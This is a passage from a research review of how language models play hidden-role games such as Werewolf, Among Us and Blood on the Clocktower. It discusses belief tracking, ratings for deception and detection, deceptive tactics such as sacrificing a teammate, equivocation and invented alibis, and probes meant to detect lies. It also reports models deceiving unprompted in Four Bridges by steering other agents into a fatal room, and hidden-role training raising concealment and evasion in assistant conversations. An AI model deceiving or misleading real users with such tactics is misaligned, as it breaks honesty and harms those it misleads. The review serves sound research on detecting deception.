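ln(p/(1 − p)) after the event = ln(p/(1 − p)) before the event + weight × direction × credibility

The weight depends on the kind of event, the direction depends on whether the event is evidence for or against the role, and the credibility depends on how much the observer trusts the source. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that Ben is a werewolf, and someone who claims to be the seer accuses him. With a weight and direction of 1, the probability rises to 36% if the credibility is 0.8, but only to 23% if it is 0.2. Gao and colleagues chose the actual values by hand, so the results are reasonable estimates, not exact applications of Bayes' rule.

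All players used the same DeepSeek model. The table groups the results by who saw the beliefs. The last two columns cover decisions for which the program had a suspect to recommend.

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Villagers' side wins | Top suspect really is a werewolf | Player chooses the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – | – |
| Villagers' side only | 150 | 25.3% | 49% | 37% |
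| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 90% | 9% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 69% | 21% |

Showing everyone the beliefs clearly changed the results. The games with and without beliefs shown used the same 200 random seeds, which gave 200 matched pairs. The villagers' side won only the game with beliefs shown in 58 pairs and only the game without them in 21, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

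The low overall match of 21% between beliefs and actions includes werewolves, who know who their partners are. Their top suspect is therefore usually a partner, whom they have good reason not to choose. When only the villagers' side saw the beliefs, players still followed them only 37% of the time, but those beliefs were weak. The top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random choice among the eight other players at the start.

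This may be why the villagers' side gained so little when it alone saw the beliefs. Its 5-point gain is about the size of the standard error. It did 6 points better when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only it did, but that difference could also be chance. It did much better when everyone saw the beliefs than when it alone did (39.0% against 25.3%), so a good part of the effect probably came from the werewolves playing worse. A list that names a partner as the top suspect may sometimes have led a werewolf to turn on that partner, but Gao and colleagues leave the cause open.

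The witch's use of poison did improve. The witch plays for the villagers' side and can poison one player during the game. Without beliefs, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and hit someone on their own side 22 times. With beliefs, they used it in 11 games and hit their own side 4 times. They poisoned a werewolf 7 times in each condition. If the prompt had only made them more cautious, correct uses should have become rarer too, so the beliefs may have helped them choose, though the numbers are too small to show that they did.

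Gao and colleagues also tried telling players more firmly to follow the beliefs. Players' choices matched the top suspect only slightly more often, 28% instead of 25%. The villagers' side won 36% of its games instead of 41%, a difference well within the margin of error for 80 games under each instruction. The researchers think the leading suspects may often have been nearly tied, which gave players little reason to prefer the top one.

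Players who saw no beliefs may instead have played worse because their prompt was still organized around beliefs but had the contents removed. Swapping the names in the list would be a sharper test. If players act on the beliefs, their votes should follow the wrong names and their side should lose more often. If the villagers' side still won more games than with an empty list, the benefit would have to come from something other than the information in the beliefs. None of the audit's eight sets of games included such a swap.

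### Looking inside the model

All of these tests rely on what a model writes or chooses. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, might show whom the model suspects without anyone having to ask it. That would be particularly useful for impostors, who have a reason to give false answers. Probes for lying are meant to detect whether a statement is deceptive and would not show whom a crewmate suspects.

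Mirakhor partly did this with 11 models whose weights are public, prompting each with "Is this player the impostor?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word, instead of having it write down a number. In games between different models, these probabilities were about as well calibrated as the written ones, and the two methods usually gave the same main suspect. In games between copies of the same model, however, the next-word probabilities were off by 22 to 42 points on average, depending on the model. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but each model supplied up to 9,000 predictions, and chance would not produce errors that large with anywhere near that many. The next-word probabilities are also still answers to a question, and the model might never have computed such an answer during play.

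A model may not use a belief that researchers can read from its activations. In Hidden Agenda, for example, crewmates that usually won and crewmates that usually lost ended up with about equally accurate information about roles in memory. To show that a model acts on a role belief, a researcher would have to change the activations that represent suspicion of one player, without changing the prompt, and see whether the model's vote changes.

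## How well do language models conceal their roles, and can it be detected?

An impostor in Among Us can mislead the other players without saying anything false. Suppose it has just killed someone in Electrical. It could lie and tell the meeting that it spent the whole round in Medbay, but it could also remark that Green has been very quiet, which may be true and still turn the others against Green. Before the meeting, it could also have misled anyone watching by standing at a task panel and pretending to work.

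In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define lying as intentionally saying something false. They define deception more broadly, as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for the agent's own advantage. They give hallucination as an example of lying without deception, but a model that hallucinates makes something up by mistake, so it doesn't meet their requirement of intent. *Telling FIBS* uses a cleaner criterion, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false, so a crewmate who misremembers a room is not lying.

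### Ratings for deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a text version of Among Us with five crewmates and two impostors. The models received the rules, which mention that impostors can fake tasks, but no examples of deception. On each turn, a model summarized what had happened, wrote a private plan and chose an action. Meetings had three rounds of discussion before the vote. The impostors also won if the game reached 50 steps.

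The researchers ran 2,054 games, filling the seven seats at random from 18 models that were popular in April 2025. They gave each model two Elo ratings, which are scores from wins and losses in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. The deception rating came from a model's games as an impostor and the detection rating from its games as a crewmate. Every rating started at 1500. An impostor's expected chance of winning was

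E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rc − Ri)/400))

where Ri is the impostor's rating and Rc is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the rating changed to

new rating = Ri + 32 × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 who faces crewmates averaging 1500 has an expected chance of 64%. Winning adds about 11.5 points and losing costs about 20.5.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than other models, but their detection ratings were similar to those of smaller models and models without reasoning training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detection.

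Both ratings count wins, however, and not successful lies or correct suspicions, so they also reward efficient killing and finished tasks.

Team size also distorts the comparison, because each seat went to a random model. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 200 points better than average in both roles. It raises its team's strength by 100 points as one of two impostors, giving a 64% win rate, but by only 40 points as one of five crewmates, giving a 56% win rate. The formula would rate the model 100 points above average at deceiving and 40 at detecting, although it is equally good at both. So some of the reported gap could arise even if reasoning models had improved equally in both roles.

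Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games between Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and the much smaller Phi-4. Llama was the better impostor and Phi-4 was the better crewmate. This fits their conclusion, but two models are too few to show a trend.

Later evidence points the other way. In *Lies We Can See*, which moves the game into Minecraft, one model controlled all the impostors and another controlled all the crewmates, so a model's results in either role did not depend on teammates run by other models. Across 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, win rates as impostor and as crewmate had a correlation of 0.71, meaning that models good in one role were usually good in the other. But this correlation is also based on wins, so it does not isolate detection either.

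### Sacrificing a teammate

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, had older models such as Llama 3.1 70B play Secret Hitler. As fascists, the models often revealed hidden information by accident, and their games were about 40% shorter than games between people. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not improve their results.

The newest models are far better at hidden-role games than models released a few months earlier. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower in which one model controlled the whole good team and another controlled the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By the Elo formula, Astra should win 92% of games between the two. The ratings cover the whole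 game, so some of the gap may come from Astra's skill at exposing evil players rather than at concealing its own role.

In Blood on the Clocktower, the evil team consists of a Demon, who kills at night, and the Demon's minions. The good team wins by executing the Demon. In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who gets information about who might be evil. Alex, a minion, was the Baron, whose power did not require him to stay alive. He privately suggested that Harper accuse him, writing "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good character who learns the role of an executed player.

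Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex. A real Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron. Harper now looked to the good team like an honest Investigator who had helped them find an evil player. Harper became the most trusted player and survived until the evil team won.

The accusation that earned Harper this trust was true, and the good players drew a reasonable conclusion from it, since someone who correctly names an evil player is more likely to be a real Investigator. Alex's message is good evidence of a second-order belief because Alex predicted, before the execution, what another player would learn and how that would change the group's opinion of Harper.

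It is weaker evidence that the model was tracking a particular player's beliefs. Sacrificing a teammate to gain trust is a familiar tactic among human players, and a model could have learned it from text. Alex also only had to predict how a sensible player would react, not what this Undertaker thought of Harper at the time. A researcher could replay the same moment in a game where everyone knows there is no Undertaker and see whether Alex still volunteers.

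Another of Patel's games gives more direct evidence that a model can distinguish what it knows from what others know. Claude Opus 5.5 played a minion who would become the new Demon if the old one died, and it noted privately that the good players "wouldn't have any way to know" about the change. It then voted to execute its own Demon and proposed that, if the game continued afterward, the group should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint makes the good team lose at once. The Saint agreed to the proposal, not knowing that the game could continue after the Demon's death.

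Patel chose both examples because they were striking, so they show what these models can do but not how often they do it. Such plans seem to be rare in weaker models. In 192 of the Minecraft games, played by GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, only one move was labeled as a planned sacrifice of a teammate.

### What impostors say and do

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 text games of Among Us played by Llama 3.2. A Gemini model sorted the deceptive remarks by type, classing 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal speech), 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment. The paper suggests that safety training discourages false statements but leaves room for vague ones.

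These impostors also made few factual claims, so they had few chances to lie about where they had been. About 98% of their remarks were directives, such as a proposal to check a room together. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. The paper interprets this as a response to suspicion, but those games also have more meetings and therefore more talk. None of the three types predicted which side won.

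The Minecraft games show nearly the reverse pattern, so a preference for vagueness is not a general trait of language models. In the 192 games with GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, a language model labeled 4,124 deceptive verbal acts (92%) as falsification, such as invented alibis and false accusations, and only 368 as equivocation or concealment. Half of the impostor set-ups included a prompt with deceptive tactics and worked examples, which may have encouraged falsification. The studies also used different categories of deception.

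*Lies We Can See* also counts deception without words. It identifies 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 of them physical, including pretending to do a task, stalking a victim and choosing to kill when nobody is watching. The table shows how strongly the number of such acts in a game correlated with an impostor win.

| Act | Type | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|
| Killing when no witness is near | movement | 0.43 |
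| Fleeing after a kill | movement | 0.41 |
| Leaving a body unreported | movement | 0.27 |
| Turning a target's own words against them | speech | 0.21 |
| Stalking before a kill | movement | 0.21 |
| Accusing the accuser | speech | 0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | speech | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | movement | −0.07 |

The paper concludes that movement matters more than speech. But impostors win mainly by killing crewmates, and each extra kill creates another chance to record an unseen kill or an escape. These acts would correlate with winning even if they deceived nobody. The low numbers for speech are also unsurprising, since 98 of the crewmates' 105 wins came from finishing tasks and only 7 from voting out the impostors.

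Faking tasks appears more important when models are compared with each other. In a larger set of 1,152 games, the three best impostor models pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, while the three worst did so 1.9 times. Among the best three, the two Gemini models relied most on acting like ordinary crewmates, whereas Kimi K2.5 relied most on false statements in meetings. These comparisons cover only six models, so they are only suggestive.

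All these agents received a text description of the whole map, including where they had last seen other players. In one trial, impostors with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games. The results therefore show how models deceive when a program helps them keep track of their surroundings.

### Do models hide better than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo predicted which two players were mafia members from transcripts with the roles removed.

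| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken per game, approximately | 29,500 | 430 |
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, but the difference they found is too small to support this. GPT-4-Turbo read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on, which produced 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if all these transcripts were independent, the 6-point difference in how often GPT-4-Turbo found at least one mafia member would have a standard error of about 7 points. Subtracting the results of random guessing also removes about 40% of the difference, because the human games had slightly fewer players on average.

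GPT-4o also produced about 70 times as much text per game as the people, who typed messages of about six words, so one format may have been easier for GPT-4-Turbo to read. The study counts everything a mafia member says as a lie, so it measures how well players hide their role rather than how well they lie.

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers in 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 models. Leaving out special roles such as the seer matters because a seer has inspection results to report and so talks differently from a villager, whether or not anyone is lying.

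Compared with villagers, the werewolves used slightly more words that express certainty, and also more that express uncertainty, and they sounded less aggressive. Their language also seemed more emotional, but this effect almost vanished when Cui and colleagues removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their dictionary. One werewolf had used it to argue that two matching reports were too much of a coincidence, not to express emotion. Human raters, who did not know the roles, found that werewolves gave more excessive defensive explanations.

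Five language models then judged whether single remarks came from a werewolf or a villager, after seeing two examples of each from the same speaker model. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even one remark therefore contains some information about a player's role, though far too little to identify it reliably.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the role itself changes a model's wording by having six models write speeches for the same 200 moments in recorded games. When prompted to play a werewolf but speak like a villager, the models used more words of certainty than when they played a villager, though the increase was only about one word in 600. The instruction changed along with the role, so either could have caused the increase.

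### What a lie detector detects

A model's activations might reveal more than its words. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations from layer 20 of Phi-4's 40 layers. The training examples were unrelated to Among Us. One set, for instance, paired factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. GPT-4o mini labeled the players' turns in Among Us for lying and for deception, and the researchers checked how well the probes' scores matched these labels.

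Probes trained on a simple set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples reached an AUROC of 0.94 for detecting lying and 0.99 for detecting deception. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note, however, that the deception label nearly coincides with the impostor role. The prompt states that role at the start and ends with a list of the impostors. The model processes this information before it writes anything, so the activations for every later word can carry it. A probe could therefore score very well by detecting the role alone.

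Suppose all players take equally many turns, and only impostors' turns are labeled as lies or deception. If 90% of impostors' turns are labeled deceptive, a probe that gives every impostor a high score and every crewmate a low one reaches an AUROC of 0.98, because its only errors are on the few impostor turns that are not deceptive. If half of the impostors' turns contain lies, the same probe reaches 0.92 for lying.

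| Label | Assumed share of turns with the label | Role alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 90% of impostors', no crewmates' | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Lying | 50% of impostors', no crewmates' | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Falsehood, balanced across roles | 50% of impostors', 50% of crewmates' | 0.50 | – |

The shares are invented, but they show that scores like those reported are possible without recognizing any lies. Probes trained on dishonesty also failed to separate true from false answers to factual questions when no instruction mentioned honesty, which suggests that they respond to something other than falsehood. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think the probes failed because the model is not trying to deceive anyone in that case. If so, the probes may detect that a model is playing a dishonest part, which an impostor does throughout the game.

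A probe that relies on the player's role would still be useful for finding impostors, but it would not show which of their statements to disbelieve. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list this reliance as a possible weakness. They also looked at the probes' scores word by word and saw them respond to signs of deceptive thinking.

The researchers could detect impostors from a model's activations but could not control their behavior by changing those activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can label. In Llama 3.3, a feature labeled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. Small changes to such features during play had no effect, and large ones made the impostors hallucinate.

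### Separating the lie from the role

A dataset needs truthful impostors and lying crewmates to test whether a probe detects lies rather than roles. *Telling FIBS* provides both. Its FIBS collection has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, one of which uses the Among Us game of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. Each example in that group is one statement from a meeting, and there are 1,616 examples for each combination of role (impostor or crewmate) and statement (true or false). A probe that responds only to the role would therefore get an AUROC of 0.50.

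Ordinary play does not produce such a balance, so all the lying crewmates and most of the truthful impostors had to be added artificially. These players' statements may differ in style from spontaneous ones, which could give a probe another shortcut.

FIBS trains probes on the Among Us examples and tests them mainly on other tasks. Its main results show that training on varied falsehoods carries over to new situations, but they don't measure how well a probe can tell a lying impostor from a truthful one. In SHADE-Arena, where an agent secretly pursues a second goal while doing office work, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best system that read only the agent's messages and actions.

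Another test comes closer to separating a lie from its context. It used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two such models could give the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other, so the wording alone couldn't show which was lying. The probe's scores for the eight models ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91. Asking each model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", worked about as well as the probe, with the same rounded median.

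*WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, also distinguishes lying from having a deceptive role. During play, both the speaker and the other players label each statement as honest or deceptive. Comparing the two sets of labels could show which lies the listeners missed and which honest statements they doubted.

### Able or willing?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso describe their sandbox as a test of whether models can deceive, not whether they are willing to, since impostors must deceive to win. Training can increase this ability, as it did for the Minions that learned to steer votes and perhaps for the early agents rewarded for misleading others. These results do not show what a model would do without a deceptive role.

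*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose whether to be Cooperators, who work together on missions, or Defectors, who secretly sabotage them. The missions take place in ten settings, including childcare, hospital resources and loan applications. All 12 models tested were willing to defect, hide their intentions and lie. Choosing to defect is stronger evidence of willingness to deceive than playing an assigned role, but defecting is still an option the game offers, with its own rewards.

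*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing the deceptive role. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is the death room. Only one agent knows which room is which, and the others do not know that anyone does. An agent scores 2 points for being alone in a food room, 1 for sharing it with one other agent, and 0 for sharing it with two or more. An agent that enters the death room loses 1 point.

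The informed agent has a reason to deceive, although the instructions don't tell it to. If everyone avoided the death room and spread out as evenly as possible, two agents would score 2 and two would score 1, an average of 1.5. If another agent enters the death room, the informed agent can have a food room to itself and score 2. Keeping the secret is therefore worth about half a point.

Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73% of all games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models from the same company were not more honest.

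The 73% figure depends on a broad definition that includes staying silent while others plan to enter the death room. Grok 4.6 either did this or endorsed such a plan in 69% of its games. Silence is easier to excuse here because the prompt describes the information as secret and asks every agent to maximize its score. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 went beyond keeping the secret and suggested the death room to another agent, in 90% and 82% of their games respectively.

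Outright false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge were the main form of deception in only 1 of the 392 games. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games with this kind of false statement rose to 42, and in 39 of them the informed agent denied having the information when asked. As with the vague impostors in Among Us, a low rate of lying may be partly due to a lack of direct questions.

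The models may also have deceived more readily because they saw the situation as a game. In another version, the informed agent learned that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. Models would have little reason to react if they regarded the deaths as fictional or if they didn't care about the other agents, and this experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

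Agents did not always believe honest warnings. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% of all other games. Agents entered the death room 44% of the time when they openly doubted a warning and 21% of the time when they did not. When everyone knew that somebody was informed, an agent entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 games with an honest informed agent.

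Casey and colleagues also tried to make Qwen3.6-27B more honest. Without intervention, it deceived in 86% of games. Steering its activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced this to zero at the strongest setting, and training it for honesty reduced it to 6%. The steering worked much better than the attempt with Llama in Among Us, though Casey and colleagues note that the same method had already suppressed deception by impostors in that game. The informed agent did worse when it was more honest. It had a food room to itself in 80% of games before the intervention, but in only 27% with the strongest steering and 37% after the training.

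## How do hidden-role games compare with purely competitive games?

In a purely competitive game, such as two-player poker or rock-paper-scissors, players know who their opponent is, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A player can be safe from exploitation without knowing anything else about the opponent.

### A bluff that works against anyone

Suppose Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and only she sees it. She can show it at once or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his first chip, or call by adding a second one, which makes Ann show the card. When the card is shown, Ann wins the pot if it is high and Bob wins if it is low.

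Ann's best plan is to bet every time with a high card and to bluff one time in three with a low card.

| Bob's answer to a bet | Ann's result with a high card | Ann's average with a low card | Ann's average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | +1 | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Always calls | +2 | 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × (−1) = −4/3 | +1/3 |

Ann wins a third of a chip per hand on average, whatever Bob does. Bob can stop her from winning more by calling two-thirds of her bets, because she then loses one chip on average when she bluffs, the same as when she shows the low card. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a value, an average result that each side can guarantee with a fixed strategy.

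Ann doesn't need to model Bob in this game, but she could earn more by doing so. If he always folds, she wins one chip per hand by betting every time. The risk is that he notices and starts calling every bet, which drops her average to zero.

### Cards, partners and talk

Poker players still need beliefs about each other's cards. If Ann follows her plan, she has a high card in three out of four bets, so when she bets, Bob should think there is a 1/4 chance she is bluffing. The poker program DeepStack estimates the value of a position with a neural network that takes in a probability for every hand each player might hold, much as DeepRole's networks take in a probability for every assignment of roles. Hidden-role games differ from purely competitive games in what players infer, whether they have to find partners, and whether talk can help them.

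In a purely competitive card game, Bob has to infer how strong Ann's hand is, but he already knows that she wants him to lose. A villager in a hidden-role game has to work out whose side every other player is on, because whether to trust a piece of advice depends on who gives it.

The guarantee is also weaker when players have partners because, as in Avalon, it holds only for a team that shares a plan. Ann's plan is safe whatever Bob does, but two villagers can each follow a sensible plan and lose together, for instance if one votes for the seer's suspect while the other waits for a second inspection.

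In a purely competitive game such as two-player poker, if Ann could make Bob fold more often by saying "I have a high card", she would say it with a low card too, so Bob should ignore what she says. In a hidden-role game, most speakers share the listener's goal, and honest information can help both.

In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) built an environment of 22 games for language models and measured how much discussion helps by replaying some of the games on the same deals without it. Without discussion, the werewolves' win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from 56% to 73%. The share of votes that villagers other than the seer cast for a werewolf fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. Villagers controlled by GPT-5-mini won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it.

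Removing the discussion also removed a chance to reason in writing before the vote, so the researchers ran a third version in which each player wrote private thoughts instead of speaking. The werewolves still won 69% of the time, so the villagers had mainly benefited from hearing one another. Much of that benefit came from the seer's inspection results, which a listener can use without being good at reading people. In Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin and the Assassin, removing discussion raised the spies' win rate from 59% to 70%. This helped the spies less than it helped the werewolves because players could still see team proposals, votes and mission results.

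### What hidden-role training transfers to

If hidden-role games require different skills from competitive games, training on one kind should help less with the other. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the results of Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, and also tested it on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. All six games have hidden roles, but not all have a minority of players who know more than the rest. In Undercover, two players hold a slightly different secret word from the other four, and nobody is told which side they are on. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the group is trying to guess. In Chameleon, only one player doesn't know the secret word.

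The table shows how often the model beat Gemma-3-27B.

| Stage of training | Three trained games | Three untrained games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 39% |
| After imitating stronger models | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 updates on wins and losses | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 updates | 86% | 45% |

Imitation helped only with the games it covered, while learning from wins and losses also helped with new ones. But the 54% figure is favorable because the researchers chose the 180-update version for its results on the untrained games. When they repeated the whole run, the model again reached 81% on the trained games but only 38% on the untrained ones, about where it had started. Ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 46% on the untrained games after 240 updates, and all ten ended above the imitation stage. Some transfer is therefore likely, but the gain is probably closer to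 6 percentage points than to 15.

Longer training hurt the model most when it had to hide its role. Between 180 and 240 updates, its wins as the spies in Resistance fell from 52 to 27 out of 60, and the share of their missions on which the spies played "fail" dropped from 98% to 60%. Caught chameleons could still win by naming the secret word, but their success at this fell from 92% to 37%.

The gains from training on wins and losses carried over to a new opponent only when the model played the majority. Over all six games, its win rate for the majority rose from 44% to 61% against Gemma and from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played in training. For the hidden side, the rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 38% against Qwen3.8-27B. The model had apparently learned to fool Gemma rather than opponents in general. The majority's gain may have carried over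 because it depends more on teammates, and in these tests the model controlled the whole team. Villagers trained by Zhang and colleagues, who also shared one model, beat unfamiliar opponents too.

He and colleagues then entered the model in 17 *SocialGym* games against nine other models. Its overall Elo rating was 42 points higher than after the imitation stage (95% interval 18 to 66). Its rating in hidden-role games rose by 71 points, but its ratings did not change significantly in matrix games such as rock-paper-scissors, bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, or games about open alliances. Larger and smaller versions of Qwen3 showed the same pattern, except that they also improved at Bargaining, where two players repeatedly split ten tokens. This is the most direct evidence that hidden-role training teaches something specific to hidden-role games, though small gains elsewhere could have gone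 undetected.

The training also affected conversations outside games. In AI-LieDar, a test where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper, the share of conversations in which the model told outright falsehoods fell from 47% after imitation to 31% after 240 updates. Partial lies, which conceal or evade, rose from 27% to 45%, and truthful answers did not change significantly. A similar shift occurred in the games. After 180 updates, the hidden players accused people they knew to be innocent more often than after imitation, but made fewer statements they knew to be false.

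Written advice transfers less well than training, and advice from one hidden-role game can hurt play in another. He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself and write a strategy guide for later games. A guide based on the same game raised its rating by an average of 51 points across Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance, mostly because werewolves with the guide won 67% of their games instead of 37%. Guides based only on the other two games lowered its rating by 13 points, which could be chance, and Qwen3-32B's by 45.

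### What competitive training transfers to

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models by self-play on three two-player games, mainly to study general reasoning. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn Poker, a three-card game not much larger than Ann and Bob's. Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests, mostly of mathematics. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while training the model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%.

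The trained model also did better at games it had not practiced. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, its win rate rose from 8% to 32% at Snake, from 0.2% to nearly 100% at Pig Dice, and from 50% to 84% at Truth and Deception. But the instruction-tuned model, without any game training, already won 25% of games at Snake, 98% at Pig Dice and 76% at Truth and Deception. Much of the apparent transfer may come from learning to answer properly and make sensible moves. The gain at Truth and Deception is more interesting because it exceeds what instruction tuning achieved, but players of that game know who their opponent is.

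*GameSmith* (2026) is a follow-up that trains on artificially generated competitive games. Its model won 42.5% of its matches against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 33.5% for the model trained on the three *SPIRAL* games. But the *GameSmith* model was already ahead after the imitation stage, before any self-play. Comparisons between kinds of games therefore need to measure this stage separately, because an advantage that appears to come from self-play may come from the imitation examples.

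Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison in *MARSHAL* by training three copies of Qwen3-4B with the same method, each on a different two-player game. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker are competitive. Hanabi is cooperative, and its players see their partner's cards but not their own, so they must infer why their partner gave a particular hint. The table shows how each trained model did at larger games of all three kinds, and how well it answered mathematics and science questions when several copies of it debated or worked together. The game scores are normalized, and those for the two competitive games are averages over moving first and second.

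| Training game | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em poker | Larger Hanabi | Questions, debating | Questions, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 16.3 | 46.2 | 33.9 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| None | – | – | – | 72.5 | 79.1 |

Each copy did best at a larger game related to the one it trained on, and the advantage was largest in poker. This pattern nearly disappeared outside games. The researchers conclude that competitive training helps with debate and cooperative training helps with teamwork, but the poker and Hanabi copies tied at teamwork, and the differences in debate are tiny. One of the seven tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by about half a point.

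Jiang and colleagues used self-play both in their Werewolf experiment and to train Qwen2.5-7B on SOTOPIA, a collection of conversations between two characters with private and often opposing goals, such as a buyer and a seller. GPT-5 scored each conversation on criteria such as goal completion and believability, and the scores served as the reward. The trained model then outscored the original on those criteria and, by a wider margin, on five others it had not trained on, including empathy and willingness to compromise. A GPT-5 model was the judge in both training and evaluation. Because the researchers used a different model for Werewolf, the results do not show whether practice at negotiation helps with hidden roles or vice versa.

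Results also differ on which opponent is best for training. In *SPIRAL*, self-play improved reasoning more than training against a fixed model did. In *MARSHAL*, a copy of the model trained at Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored zero at every game except the smallest version of poker. But He and colleagues got their best results by training one learner with fixed teammates against a fixed opponent. Their self-play run broke down after about 90 updates. When the learner controlled its whole team, it won 80% of the time in games it had trained on but only 47% of the time in games it hadn't.

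The presence of teammates in hidden-role games could explain the contrast. Copies of an agent on opposite sides exploit each other's bad habits, whereas copies on the same side can settle on a private convention, as the Among Us crewmates did when they all fell silent. This explanation is only a possibility, because the studies used different training methods. The gap between 54% and 47% is also smaller than the gap between the two runs of the single-learner method.

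### Do the same models win both kinds of game?

If one general skill decided every game, the same models should rank highest in all of them. He, Zhou and Sap had ten models play one another in every role. The table gives the ranks of six of these models in three families of games.

| Model | Hidden-role games | Bluffing games | Matrix games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 4 |
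| Gemma3-27B | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The strongest model leads all three, but the order below it changes a great deal. The hidden-role ranking correlates at 0.88 with the ranking for games about open alliances, but only at about 0.44 with matrix games and 0.37 with bluffing games. Rankings from random halves of the data agree far better, so the differences are not due to too few games. They could still be due to too few models, because with only ten, an observed correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

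The comparison is also not strictly between hidden-role games and purely competitive ones. In the bluffing games, players hide cards or dice, but they play in groups of three or four with no fixed sides. Among the matrix games, only rock-paper-scissors is purely competitive by its own rules. Random play is an equilibrium in that game, so even a skilled model cannot beat a random player in the long run. This partly explains why the median model was only 10 Elo points better than random play in matrix games, compared with 205 in hidden-role games.

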